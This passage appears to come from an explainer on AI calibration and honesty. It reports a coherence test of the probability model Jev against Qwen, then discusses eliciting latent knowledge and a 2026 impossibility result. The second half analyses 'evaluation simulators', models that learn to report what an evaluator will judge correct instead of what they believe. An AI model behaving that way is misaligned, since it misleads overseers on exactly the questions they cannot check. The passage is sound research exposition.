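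Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran a more detailed test on Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe says it trained Jev for calibrated decisions. The test used 160 items, each with three labels, exactly one of which applies. For example, a statement might follow from a passage, contradict it, or do neither. For each label k, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. A tenth question asked which of the three applied. If sₖ, nₖ, dₖ and cₖ are the resulting probabilities, with cₖ taken from the tenth question, the laws of probability require

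sₖ + nₖ = 1, dₖ = nₖ, cₖ = sₖ and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 1.

Jev was compared with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. One way of getting Qwen's probabilities was to take the probability it gave to "yes" as its next word, and the other was to ask it to write down a probability.

| | Jev | Qwen, next word | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of sₖ + nₖ from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "yes" to a statement and its negation (of 480) | 31 | 4 | 47 |
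| Pairs with "no" to both (of 480) | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average of s₁ + s₂ + s₃ | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Jev came closest to coherence on negations, but its violations were about five times what differences between repeated answers would explain. The probabilities it gave the same label in the yes/no and multiple-choice formats also differed by 0.09 on average. Jev's greater confidence does not fully explain why it did better than Qwen. On pairs where Jev and the next-word version gave similar probabilities to the first statement, Jev's average violation was 0.028, compared with 0.257 for the next-word version.

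The test can also reveal miscalibration without an answer key. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the average probability for a single label must be one third. Jev's average was 0.38, which means its probabilities were too high on average. A calibration test using only the multiple-choice questions would not show this error, because Jev's probabilities there always sum to 1. Calibration tests also average over many questions, so opposite errors on different items can cancel.

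Li, He and Li acknowledge that their test has limits. They used one wording for each kind of question, and Jev's answers to the two descriptions of "not this label" differed by 0.060, about as much as its answers violated the negation rule. Some of the apparent incoherence may therefore be sensitivity to wording. They tested only one ordinary language model, with its reasoning turned off, and another study found that GPT-5's answers satisfy the negation rule almost perfectly. Qwen's two sets of probabilities also erred in opposite directions on negations, so it is unclear which set, if either, should count as its credences.

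A model can also satisfy every equation above with uninformative probabilities, by giving one third to each single label and two thirds to each complement. Jev did better than this, since its most probable label matched the reference label on 64% of items, but checking accuracy requires an answer key.

### Questions nobody can check

Like a random audit, training on a proper score requires known answers, so it can't cover propositions that nobody can check. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the resulting problem of training a model to report what it believes even when its trainers can't check the answer.

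*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem with causal diagrams that record which variables each party can observe. A variable is latent for the trainers if they can't observe it directly, so their reward can't depend directly on it. Some latent variables later become observable. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope. The answers to forecasting questions also become observable in time, but whether an option nobody tried would have succeeded usually stays latent.

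Friedl's team call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the model. They prove that in suitable conditions the two coincide for a capable enough model. Rewarding true answers therefore seems like a way to train honesty, but trainers reward the answers they judge to be true, and those judgments can be wrong.

Suppose a company trains a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, using an engineer's verdicts as the answer key. An honest model reports whether it thinks the code is correct. An evaluation simulator, as Friedl and colleagues call it, predicts what the engineer will say. Suppose each model is always certain and right about what it predicts, and the company trains on 1,000 pieces of code. If the engineer makes no mistakes, both models have a Brier score of 0. If she makes 20, the honest model's measured score is 0.02 and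 the simulator's is still 0.

Two theorems generalize this. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that always does as well as possible on the reward is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, the honest model and the simulator get the same reward, and training that doesn't favor either of two equally capable models may produce either one. In the example, the two models would disagree about code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where the company most needs the model's opinion.

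A proper scoring rule doesn't help, because the model then does best to report the probability that the engineer will call the code correct, rather than the probability that it is correct. Similarly, if a newspaper reviews only some forecasts, its scoring rule is proper for a different question from the one it asked. The simulator need not be trying to deceive anyone, since training may have produced it only because it fits the answer key.

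The impossibility result is narrower than the paper's title implies. It shows that training based only on a model's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but not how often such training would fail. It also assumes that the trainers and the model describe the world with the same variables, which probably makes the problem easier than it really is. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on a model's internal workings as a direction for future research. But researchers would have to validate any probe of those workings on questions they can answer, and on those questions a probe that detects what the evaluator would believe could do as well as one that detects what the model believes.
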